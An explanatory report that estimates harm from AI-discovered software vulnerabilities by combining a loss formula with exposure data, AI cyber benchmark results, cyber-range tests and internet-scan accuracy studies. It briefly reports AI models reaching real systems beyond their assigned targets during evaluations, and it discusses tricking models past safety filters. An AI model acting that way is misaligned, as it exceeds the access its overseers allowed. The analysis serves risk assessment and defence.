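# Estimating the harm from AI vulnerability discovery with data on exposed systems

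## How a software flaw becomes a loss

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone break its security. Criminals and spies use vulnerabilities to steal data, extort money and take over machines. For a long time, finding one took scarce expert labour. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 50,000 sources, found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The review also tracked the consequences in public records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not changed noticeably.

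The damage from the extra vulnerabilities will depend on how many computers run the affected software, whether strangers can reach them, how their owners have set them up, and how soon the owners install fixes. Tests of an AI model don't measure any of this, so an estimate of harm has to combine the test results with data on these factors.

### The basic terms

Suppose thousands of dental practices run the same booking program, each on its own small server, so that patients can make appointments from home. A mistake in the code that checks who has logged in lets a stranger access the patient files. This mistake is a vulnerability, or "flaw" for short. *Vulnerability*, a definition page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, lists configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems as causes, along with coding mistakes.

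An exploit is a working program or input that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A patch is the vendor's fix for the flaw, and it protects a practice only after somebody there installs it. The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming public and its installation on a given system, and it varies between practices.

Once the flaw is public, it usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that the catalogue lists publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, with one record for each. A rising CVE count therefore means more disclosure. The count leaves out flaws that nobody has found or that their finders keep to themselves.

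If attackers use the flaw before a patch exists, it is a zero-day. After disclosure, it is an N-day for every practice that has yet to install the patch. (This N is a number of days, not the N in the formula below.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a zero-day as a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. For estimating damage, the existence of a patch matters more, because customers are just as exposed when the vendor knows about a flaw but hasn't fixed it.

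A known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, is a flaw that attackers have been recorded using. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one list of them, and its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. Failed attempts count as active exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not. The booking flaw could therefore enter the list before any dentist had lost anything, so although a listing is good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, it is poor evidence of the scale.

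Exposure data measure which systems outsiders can reach, what they run, how their owners have configured them, and whether they have the patch. For the booking program, they would be the number of servers that answer requests from the open internet, the share of those servers with patient login switched on, and the share still running the old version.

### From a flaw to a break-in

Finding the flaw, writing an exploit for it and breaking into a dental practice are separate tasks, and someone can succeed at one and fail at the next. A finder starts with a suspicious place in the code. Many of these are false alarms, so the finder needs a proof of concept, an input that triggers the fault on demand. Often this input only crashes the program, whereas an exploit has to turn the fault into access or control. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study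 from the AI company Anthropic, ranks the crash among the hardest steps towards an exploit but does not count it as one.

In a real campaign, attackers must also find practices that run the program, deliver the exploit to each of them and avoid detection, which takes time and resources, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Lbath and colleagues end their assessment once a flaw is proved real, so it doesn't cover intrusion. Some other tests go further, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an attack of many steps. The size of the loss also depends on what happens after a break-in. One practice may notice within the hour and restore its files from a backup, while another may pay a ransom and spend months answering to its patients.

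### Six factors

For a single flaw, the expected loss is the product of six quantities:

Expected loss = N × c × u(T) × q × s × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Booking program (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of reachable systems running the software | 20,000 servers |
| c | Share of those in a configuration that makes the flaw usable | 0.25 |
| u(T) | Share still unpatched when attackers obtain an exploit, T days after the patch | 0.4, with T = 30 |
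| q | Probability that attackers use the flaw at scale | 0.1 |
| s | Share of the remaining systems that they compromise | 0.05 |
| L | Mean loss per compromise | $30,000 |

Of the 20,000 servers, 5,000 have the setting that makes the flaw usable, and 2,000 of those still lack the patch on day 30. If attackers launch a campaign, they get into 100 of those unpatched servers, and the practices lose a total of $3 million. The chance of a campaign is one in ten, so the expected loss is $300,000, although the actual loss will be either nothing or about $3 million.

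Each share applies only to the systems that remain after the earlier factors. So u should be the unpatched share of reachable servers with the risky setting. A patching rate for all copies of the program would be misleading if owners of internet-facing servers patch sooner than everyone else. The factor s accounts for what happens after day T, when firewalls protect some servers, owners patch others during the campaign, and attackers never reach some of them.

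There is also a statistical catch. Multiplying the average of each factor gives the average loss only when the factors vary independently across flaws, and some of them probably do not. An exploit that is easy to write tends to arrive early, when u is high, and to appeal to more attackers, which raises q. For two such factors the average of the product is

E[u × q] = E[u] × E[q] + Cov(u, q)

and a positive covariance means that the product of the averages is too low.

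Multiplying a frequency, a probability and a harm is ordinary practice in risk analysis, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to prioritise patches by four criteria that correspond loosely to N, q, s and L: the exposure of the system, KEV status, how far attackers can automate the exploit, and the technical impact of a successful attack (CISA, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, the standard severity score, because severity alone is not enough to decide what to fix first.

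### Which factors AI can change

AI affects how many flaws people find, and so how many times the formula applies. It can also change T, q and s for each flaw.

T falls if a model writes the exploit faster. A patch makes the exploit easier to write, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the mistake was, which is why Xiao and colleagues call N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. A shorter T raises the expected loss most when the patching curve, the path of u over time, falls steeply. If u is 0.95 after one day and 0.2 after thirty, cutting T from thirty days to one multiplies the expected loss by almost five. If u falls only from 0.98 to 0.9 over the same period, the same cut adds about 9%.

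T also refers to the day attackers have an exploit. A laboratory that builds an exploit in an afternoon with a restricted model shows how short T could become once attackers have an equally good model. This may partly explain why laboratory results are fast while the disclosure-to-attack times that Lbath and colleagues found are steady.

The probability q depends on what attackers stand to gain. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, write that attackers might adopt an AI tool because it cuts the cost of an operation, lets them attack many victims at once, requires less skill, or gets past existing defences. Scaling and evasion also affect s, because a group that once had the staff to attack only fifty servers might attack all 2,000.

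These effects are limited because none of u, q and s can exceed 1. For the booking flaw, even a well-equipped attacker cannot push the loss above N × c × L, or $150 million, which is 500 times the original estimate. This limit depends on the number of servers, their settings and the cost of a break-in.

N, c, the patching curve and most of L describe the world that AI acts on, so researchers can measure them today without testing any model. Their values can change, including through the use of AI. Practices could use AI to install patches sooner, which would lower the curve, and attackers could use it to find the most valuable files on a server they already control, which would raise L.

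For a zero-day, u is 1 because no patch exists, and the patching curve drops out of the calculation until the vendor ships a fix. The same can hold for a short while after a fix becomes public. Open-source projects often place a correction in their public code before they release the update, and for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days. If an exploit is written during that wait, ordinary users have had no update to install. Zero-days are not necessarily the flaws that cause the largest losses, though, because s is tiny if attackers save one for a handful of chosen targets.

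### Adding up many flaws

It is tempting to run the formula for every new flaw and add the results. The sum can be badly off, in either direction.

Adding up the harm from each flaw overstates the total, because different flaws can expose the same servers. Suppose that two flaws in the booking program each let attackers into 30% of the servers. If the break-ins are independent, the share compromised at least once is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, rather than 60%. With ten such flaws at 20% each, the share is about 89%, whereas addition gives 200%. A practice also loses less from a second break-in if criminals already have its files. Attackers' capacity is limited too. A group with the staff for two campaigns a month will not run twenty just because twenty flaws are available, so q for each flaw falls as more flaws become available, unless AI also lifts the limit on staff.

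Shared patching staff push the error the other way, because each additional flaw can slow the fixing of the rest. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, combines figures from Verizon and the security firm Qualys on known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The workload grew by 78%. Teams still closed the cases they got to in a median of nine days, but the share of these vulnerabilities that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models patching as a queue in which the backlog grows whenever findings that need action arrive faster than staff can deal with them. In the model, overloaded staff also get worse at picking out the urgent findings, and a break-in spreads along the links between systems, so the loss from one flaw depends on how many others are still open on connected systems. Faghani used assumed values in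 the simulation, so the results suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos Preview, found that a doubling of disclosures did not cause congestion earlier in the chain, among the vendors that write fixes or the distributors that pass them on. Its data cover only flaws that vendors had already fixed and disclosed, so a hidden queue of unfixed flaws remains possible. The two findings are compatible if the shortage lies mainly with the organisations that install patches, in which case any estimate of u should include the number of flaws.

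### Hazard and risk

Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* connects the two by treating disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, these are the flood itself, the houses on the flood plain, and how easily those houses are damaged. ("Vulnerability" here describes the houses, so it is closer to c, u and s than to a flaw in code.) A model's ability to write an exploit for the booking program is a hazard, like the flood. A flood in an empty valley destroys nothing, and the expected loss from the exploit is likewise zero if no stranger can reach the servers or every practice has installed the patch, whatever the model scored.

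Lukošiūtė and Swanda make this argument about AI testing. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and running the test provides part of an estimate of how often the harmful event will happen. Neither step shows whether attackers will adopt the capability or how much their victims will lose if they do. In terms of the formula, a test result provides information about T and s, a little about q, and none about N, c or L. They were writing in early 2025 about much weaker models, but their argument still applies because testing a stronger model doesn't measure the missing factors either. A poor score also doesn't establish that the risk is low. Attackers may build better tools around a model than the testers did, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda also note, and a crude exploit for software on millions of reachable machines can cost far more than a sophisticated one for a program that hardly anybody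 runs.

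## What AI cyber evaluations measure and what they assume

Researchers test AI hacking ability in three main ways. They give a model a known flaw and check whether it can write an exploit, let it attack a simulated network, or count the flaws it finds in real code. Exploit tests are relevant mainly to T, the time until attackers have an exploit. Simulated attacks are relevant to s, the share of systems that attackers compromise. Searches of real code are relevant to the number of flaws, and therefore to how many times the formula applies.

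### Exploit benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to every model and score in the same way. CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all start from real flaws that people have already found and fixed.

| | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in 188 projects | 41 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code | 898 in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of Linux |
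| The model receives | A description of the flaw | A description, the source code and the patch | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw |
| Success | A crash that does not occur in the patched version | Up to 16 steps, ending with the attacker's own code running | Running unauthorised code to retrieve a secret string |

CyberGym only requires a model to cause a crash, which is far short of an exploit, so even a perfect score would reveal little about T. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the benchmark is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

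Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, divided the route from reaching the faulty code to taking control into 16 steps. A program, rather than another AI model, checks each step. The tested model gets the patch, so this is an N-day test like the one by Xiao and colleagues. V8's default defences stay on. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly all of the 41 flaws and often caused a crash, but they seldom got much further. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got its own code running, on a single flaw and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview did so on 18 flaws.

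*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) puts the total at 21 after adding runs in which the test software prompted the model to use its full budget. It also describes a flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while the one from Mythos Preview worked almost every time. An attacker may get just one attempt, so this reliability would raise s as well as shorten T. However, success on ExploitBench means control of V8 alone. In a browser, that gives an attacker control of one tab, and they would need more exploits to reach the rest of the computer.

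*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of software and withheld the patch from the models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model retrieved the secret string and an AI judge agreed that it had used the assigned flaw. With a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. When the testers reran the successful cases with the defences on, the counts fell to 45 and 21.

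Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, or 17%. But some of the flaws can only cause a crash, and the benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them allow an attacker to run code. If we count only those flaws, using the middle of that range, the success rate is 27%. Mythos Preview also retrieved the string in 69 other cases by using a different flaw, which the judge disallowed but an attacker would accept. Including those cases gives 25% of the full set. With defences on, the rate is 5%. An estimate of T for software as people run it should start near 5%, then allow for attackers who spend longer than two hours.

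With defences again off, GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an average of $23 each, or about $260 per exploit when the cost of failed attempts is included. At these prices, the cost of writing an exploit will rarely stop an attacker, so q depends more on the other costs of a campaign.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index. In June 2026, it found that Mythos Preview had arrived about seven months earlier (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) than the trend since early 2025 implied for a model this good. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. This is good evidence of a jump in models' ability to develop exploits, but the lead can't be converted into a number of days to subtract from T, because most of the tests record whether a model succeeds, not how quickly.

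Newer models have since exceeded these scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench with flaws from the previous three months. The score may have dropped partly because the model saw public write-ups of the older flaws in training, and partly because the newer flaws are harder. The 39.0% figure is more useful for N-days, because attackers working from a new patch have no write-ups to copy.

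One benchmark measures theft in dollars. Cheng and colleagues had models find flaws in 12 smart contracts (programs that hold funds on a blockchain) and steal the funds in a simulation. Thieves had exploited all 12 contracts since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million, against about $20 million for the next-best model. Capability tests generally carry no information about L, but this one does because a contract's balance is public and anyone can send it a request. The testers therefore knew both the exposure and the loss in advance, which would not be possible for a target like a dental practice, whose patient files have no published value.

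### Cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, according to the news site The Decoder, and the designers planted a chain of weaknesses in it for the model to find. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

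AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next-best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result doesn't show how it would handle the industrial part. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

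AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The designers followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

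| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

Headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI considers the results consistent with the "Critical" rating OpenAI gives both models for cyber capability.

The result's value for an estimate depends heavily on the test conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they started much like an intruder who already has a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones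 and had no cloud systems or real users. A small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

To take over a company's network, attackers must first get a foothold and then spread from there, so s is the probability of getting in times the probability of then spreading. The result therefore can't raise s above the probability of getting in. If attackers get into 5% of the networks they try, raising the chance of spreading from 30% to 100% raises s from 1.5% to 5%. Zero Energy provides evidence about spreading but little about getting in. AISI plans to separate the two in its next version, with one start outside the network and another from a foothold.

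GPT-6.2 Astra very probably beats the Zero Energy network most of the time, since twelve straight successes would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. But to estimate harm, we need to know what share of different networks the model would beat, and all twelve runs were on the same one.

The missing security team matters more for the slower model. Suppose a team has a 5% chance in each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. An attack that takes 15.4 hours then has a 0.95^15.4, or about 45%, chance of success, while one that takes 42.6 hours has a 0.95^42.6, or about 11%, chance. The 5% is invented, and a model trying to stay hidden might work more slowly. Still, of two models with the same perfect score, one could succeed four times as often as the other against a defended network, which is a reason to include the time taken in the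 estimate along with the success rate.

AISI has not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, allows a rougher comparison because it also requires a model to complete attack scenarios from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI gives 37% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June.

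### Discovery in real code

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected organisations instead of the public. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, participants use the model to find flaws in their own software so that they can fix them, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The model works on the real code, and a finding counts once the software's maintainers accept it as a genuine flaw, even if nobody has written a usable exploit. The count also includes flaws that no attacker would bother with.

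The early results look dramatic. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more vulnerabilities rated High or Critical in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite human researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

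Spending rose while the model improved. The number of flaws found is roughly the money spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. A rise of 262% is a factor of 3.6. If spending tripled, the model would account for a factor of only 1.2, and if spending stayed flat, the model would account for the full 3.6. Epoch AI had no figure for the increase in spending, so it left open how much better Mythos Preview is at discovery on a fixed budget.

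Some other evidence suggests the gain was modest. The startup AISLE claims that even small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding one in a large program, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

The curl library, which programs use to transfer data over the internet, is a better test. Few pieces of software have had as many security audits, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but curl may instead have had few left to find. Either way, most software has had far less scrutiny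 than curl, so one flaw per search would be a poor estimate for the average program.

Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models and judges the severity of flaws better. Trying to write an exploit for each suspected flaw helps it do both. Even curl's maintainers thought four false alarms was a small number. These improvements reduce the time people need to check each report, so a model could have a large practical effect even if it finds nothing that its predecessors would have missed.

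The dispute over spending matters for judging who else could have found the flaws. If the jump came mostly from higher spending, criminals with small budgets will not match it soon. If cheap older models could have found the same flaws, so could criminals, and customers were already at risk before April.

Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids some of these problems by giving models the same challenges, which require them to find zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. On this test, discovery does seem to have improved a lot from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the labels are a rough guide to what is difficult for AI.

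### Where test results overstate the risk

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they are in practice. In cyber tests, part of this gap arises because the testers provide a target that runs the vulnerable version and accepts whatever the model sends it. In the booking example, even a perfect exploit would work on at most a tenth of the reachable servers by day 30.

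A model also behaves differently when no one responds to its attack. In The Last Ones, AISI did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. The models had no reason to be careful, and may have taken routes that defenders would have blocked after the first few steps on a monitored network. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do if it had to avoid detection.

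Testers also usually remove the safeguards that public users face. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it took any action in 88% of cases, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. But they used ordinary prompts, and criminals will try to trick the model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of such attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

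Whether to discount a result for safeguards depends on the attacker, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the company's filters. The Decoder reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the results Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved on AISI's shorter tasks four months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on the leading models delay the risk by some months, and an estimate for the following year should discount little for them.

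### Where test results understate the risk

Exposure data can correct for a test target that real attackers would seldom find, but not for a test that gave the model too little time or poor tools.

Time and money limits affect the strongest models most. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well past the two-hour limit, and had not clearly levelled off when Wang and colleagues let it run for six hours. Limits on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, have the same effect. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, but that estimate used a cap of 2.5 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still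 improving at 100 million tokens.

A model can also fail tasks it could solve because the testers did not draw out its full ability, which researchers call weak elicitation. Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per ExploitGym task and no specialised tools for writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes on each task and, according to the transcripts, often declared a flaw unusable and quit. An attacker could tell it to keep trying, or switch to another model. In the two-hour tests, GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks that no other model did. All the runs in the study together solved 239 tasks, about 50% more than Mythos Preview alone.

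Benchmarks also restrict the model to the flaw or network that the testers chose, but attackers don't have this restriction. Several AI companies' models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An exploit benchmark doesn't count this kind of access, and neither does the formula for a single software flaw, because a stolen password works even on a fully patched server.

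A low success rate can be enough for an attacker with many possible targets. Suppose that a model takes over 5% of the company networks it attacks, and that each attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000 and yield 50 networks, or $3,360 per network. A ransomware gang willing to extort any company could make a good profit at that rate, though it would be useless to a spy who needs access to one particular company.

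In the benchmark and range runs, the model works alone. Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could complete a half-finished exploit. ExploitGym would score that unfinished exploit as a failure, even if it had saved the attacker a week of work.

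## Counting the systems an attacker can reach

For software on public servers, N usually comes from an internet-wide scan. The scanner contacts every public address, records the responses, and tries to identify the program that sent each one. Security organisations often publish a count within days of a disclosure, and news reports tend to repeat it as the number of vulnerable systems. The count may be twenty times too high or several times too low, depending on the method used to classify systems as vulnerable.

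### How a scan works

Each internet address has about 65,000 numbered ports, and a different program can answer on each one. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found fewer than 3% of web services on port 80, the traditional port for websites. A scanner that tries only the traditional ports will therefore miss many services.

Their paper describes Censys, a search engine for internet-connected systems that began at the University of Michigan and is now a company. Censys builds its records in four steps:

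1. It sends a connection request to an address and port and waits for a reply. It sends 26.5 million of these requests a second, which is enough to try about 200 common ports on every IPv4 address (the older and more widely used kind of address) each day. Trying all 65,000 ports takes nine months, so Censys also uses statistical models to predict where services are likely to be.
2. It identifies the type of service. A reply alone doesn't prove that a working service is there, so Censys tries the opening exchange of various protocols, such as those for web pages and email, until it gets an answer it can recognise.
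3. It identifies the product by comparing details of the answer, such as the page title, with about 10,000 known patterns. A match can give the manufacturer, the model and the software version.
4. It tags the system with the CVEs that affect that product and version.

A dental practice's server would first appear as an open port, then as a website, then as a site running version 3.1 of a booking program, and finally as vulnerable to a login flaw.

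A mistake in an early step carries through to the count. Shodan, an older search engine of the same kind, listed 216,000 systems as running CODESYS, software for industrial controllers. Durumeric and colleagues found that only about 2,600 of them did, so the count was about 80 times too high even before anyone checked the controllers for flaws. Shodan had applied the label to anything on a certain port whose reply contained the words "operating" and "system", which included hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services.

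### Coverage and stale records

To estimate how many services Censys misses, Durumeric and colleagues scanned a random 0.1% of all combinations of IPv4 address and port in August 2024. They estimate that Censys finds 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports and 97% on the top hundred, but only 62% across all ports. A count of a product that nearly always runs on a popular port therefore needs little correction. If the booking servers were scattered over arbitrary ports and Censys listed 12,400 of them, a better estimate would be 12,400 / 0.62, or 20,000.

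Scan records also go out of date. Owners switch servers off, and internet providers give machines new addresses, so an old record may describe a system that is no longer at that address. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and then contacted every service the engines listed.

| Search engine | Services it reports | Share still there | Estimated live services, without duplicates |
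|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Fofa | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |

In a comparison run by Censys employees, the search engines that reported the most services had the least accurate records. Censys ranked first, which calls for some caution, but the ranking matches the age of the records, which anyone can look up. Every Censys record was less than 48 hours old, while some of ZoomEye's were more than three years old. The comparison checked only whether services still existed, and a live service can have the wrong CVE tag.

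There is no ideal time to delete a record. An engine that does so at the first failed contact temporarily drops servers from the count during brief network faults, but waiting means counting some servers that have gone. Censys rescans any record older than 24 hours, according to its *Scanning FAQ*, and Durumeric and colleagues report that Censys removes a service 72 hours after contact fails.

The age of the records matters most when T is short. In a test with 100 newly created servers, Censys took an average of 12 hours to find them and Shodan took 77. Shodan may also leave up to about 15 days between scans of the same system. If attackers have an exploit one day after the patch, a count from two-week-old records mostly reflects how many systems were exposed before the patch existed. If the exploit takes 30 days, a delay of a few days makes little difference.

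Attacks sometimes begin before anyone has counted the exposed systems. In December 2025, attackers started using React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used set of components for building websites. The security company CrowdSec saw the first attacks about 12 hours before it saw the first vulnerability scanner checking for the flaw.

Many of the totals in news reports come from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit. Shadowserver's *Who we are* says it scans 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses a day, on 148 ports each. It publishes totals for individual flaws, but the public can't search its data for individual systems as they can on Shodan and Censys. Shadowserver's *Is scanning legal?* explains that it sends details of individual systems only to vetted owners of the networks they are on.

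### Version numbers and test requests

When a scanner connects to a program, the program often sends back a banner, a line of text with its name and version. The scanner can look up the version in a list of CVEs and tag the system without further contact. This takes little work per flaw, so it can be done for thousands of flaws. But vendors sometimes fix a flaw without changing the version number, and a banner rarely shows whether the owner has switched on the setting required to exploit the flaw.

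A scanner can instead send a test request, a message that a vulnerable system answers differently from a patched one. Somebody has to write a separate test for each flaw and make sure it does no damage, and for some flaws no safe test is possible. In 2024 Shodan tagged 8,199 CVEs from banners and only 38 from test requests.

The two methods measure different parts of the formula, and some published counts use neither. Shadowserver's *Vulnerable HTTP Report* lists its checks for more than a hundred flaws and includes counts from each method as well as counts that use neither.

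| What the scanner established | What the count approximates | Example from Shadowserver |
|---|---|---|
| The product is there | N | A component of the Kubernetes server software, tagged only as "possible" because the scan can't tell whether it has the patch |
| The product is there in an old version | N × u | Most of the flaws on the list |
| A test request succeeded | N × c × u | React2Shell |

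If an estimate starts from a count of successful test requests and then multiplies by c and u, it applies both discounts twice. In the booking example, a good test on day 30 would find 2,000 servers. Multiplying that by 0.25 and 0.4 again would leave 200, and the expected loss would be ten times too low.

The opposite mistake is to treat a count of products as a count of vulnerable systems. In April 2026, attackers were using a flaw in FortiClient EMS, a program for managing office computers. Shadowserver was tracking nearly 2,000 copies on the open internet, but a news report listed in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* noted that nobody knew how many had the patch or a vulnerable configuration. The 2,000 is an estimate of N, and c and u have to come from other sources. Occasionally a product count is enough. D-Link will never fix a known flaw in some of its storage devices because they are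 too old, so u stays at 1 and every reachable device is probably vulnerable.

A scanner can also reach a system on a different port from the one the exploit needs. For several flaws in VMware's vCenter, Shadowserver reads the version from the web page, but an attacker has to reach another service on the same machine. Shadowserver therefore adds a second tag if that service is also open. Only systems with both tags belong in N, since a system is reachable only if the attacker can send it the input the exploit requires.

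### The Delft study

In *Trust but Verify*, Huang, Griffioen and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology tested how often the tags are right. They compared three commercial services (Shodan, ONYPHE and LeakIX) with their own scans, which they ran using Nuclei, a free tool with test requests written by volunteers.

The researchers chose 37 CVEs. Shodan tagged systems with 17 of these based on test requests and with the other 20 based on banners. For each CVE, the researchers took up to 15,000 of the systems that Shodan had tagged in the first three weeks of July 2024. This gave them 104,930 endpoints, each a combination of an address and a port. Between 28 July and 17 August they tested every endpoint for all 37 flaws and repeated this five times, so that a patch installed during that period would show up as a change in the results. In an average round, about 27% of the endpoints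 did not respond, although Shodan had tagged them only weeks before. The researchers also dropped endpoints whose results changed between rounds, then compared the results for the rest with what the three services had reported during the same weeks.

The comparison of banner tags covered 21 CVEs, including two that had both kinds of tag. For 18 of the 21, Nuclei's results contradicted more than 95% of Shodan's banner tags. Shodan warns users that these tags contain many false positives and recommends them as a starting point for investigation. But most of the vulnerable systems that Nuclei found had no banner tag for the flaw, so an investigator who started from the tags would have missed them.

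For the two flaws that Shodan tagged both from banners and by testing, Huang and colleagues found no endpoint in both sets, which they give as a further reason to distrust banners. This evidence is limited, because Shodan may keep a single tag for each flaw on each system and change it from "unverified" to "verified" when a test succeeds. The sets could then never overlap, however good the banners were. The contradictions from Nuclei don't have this problem.

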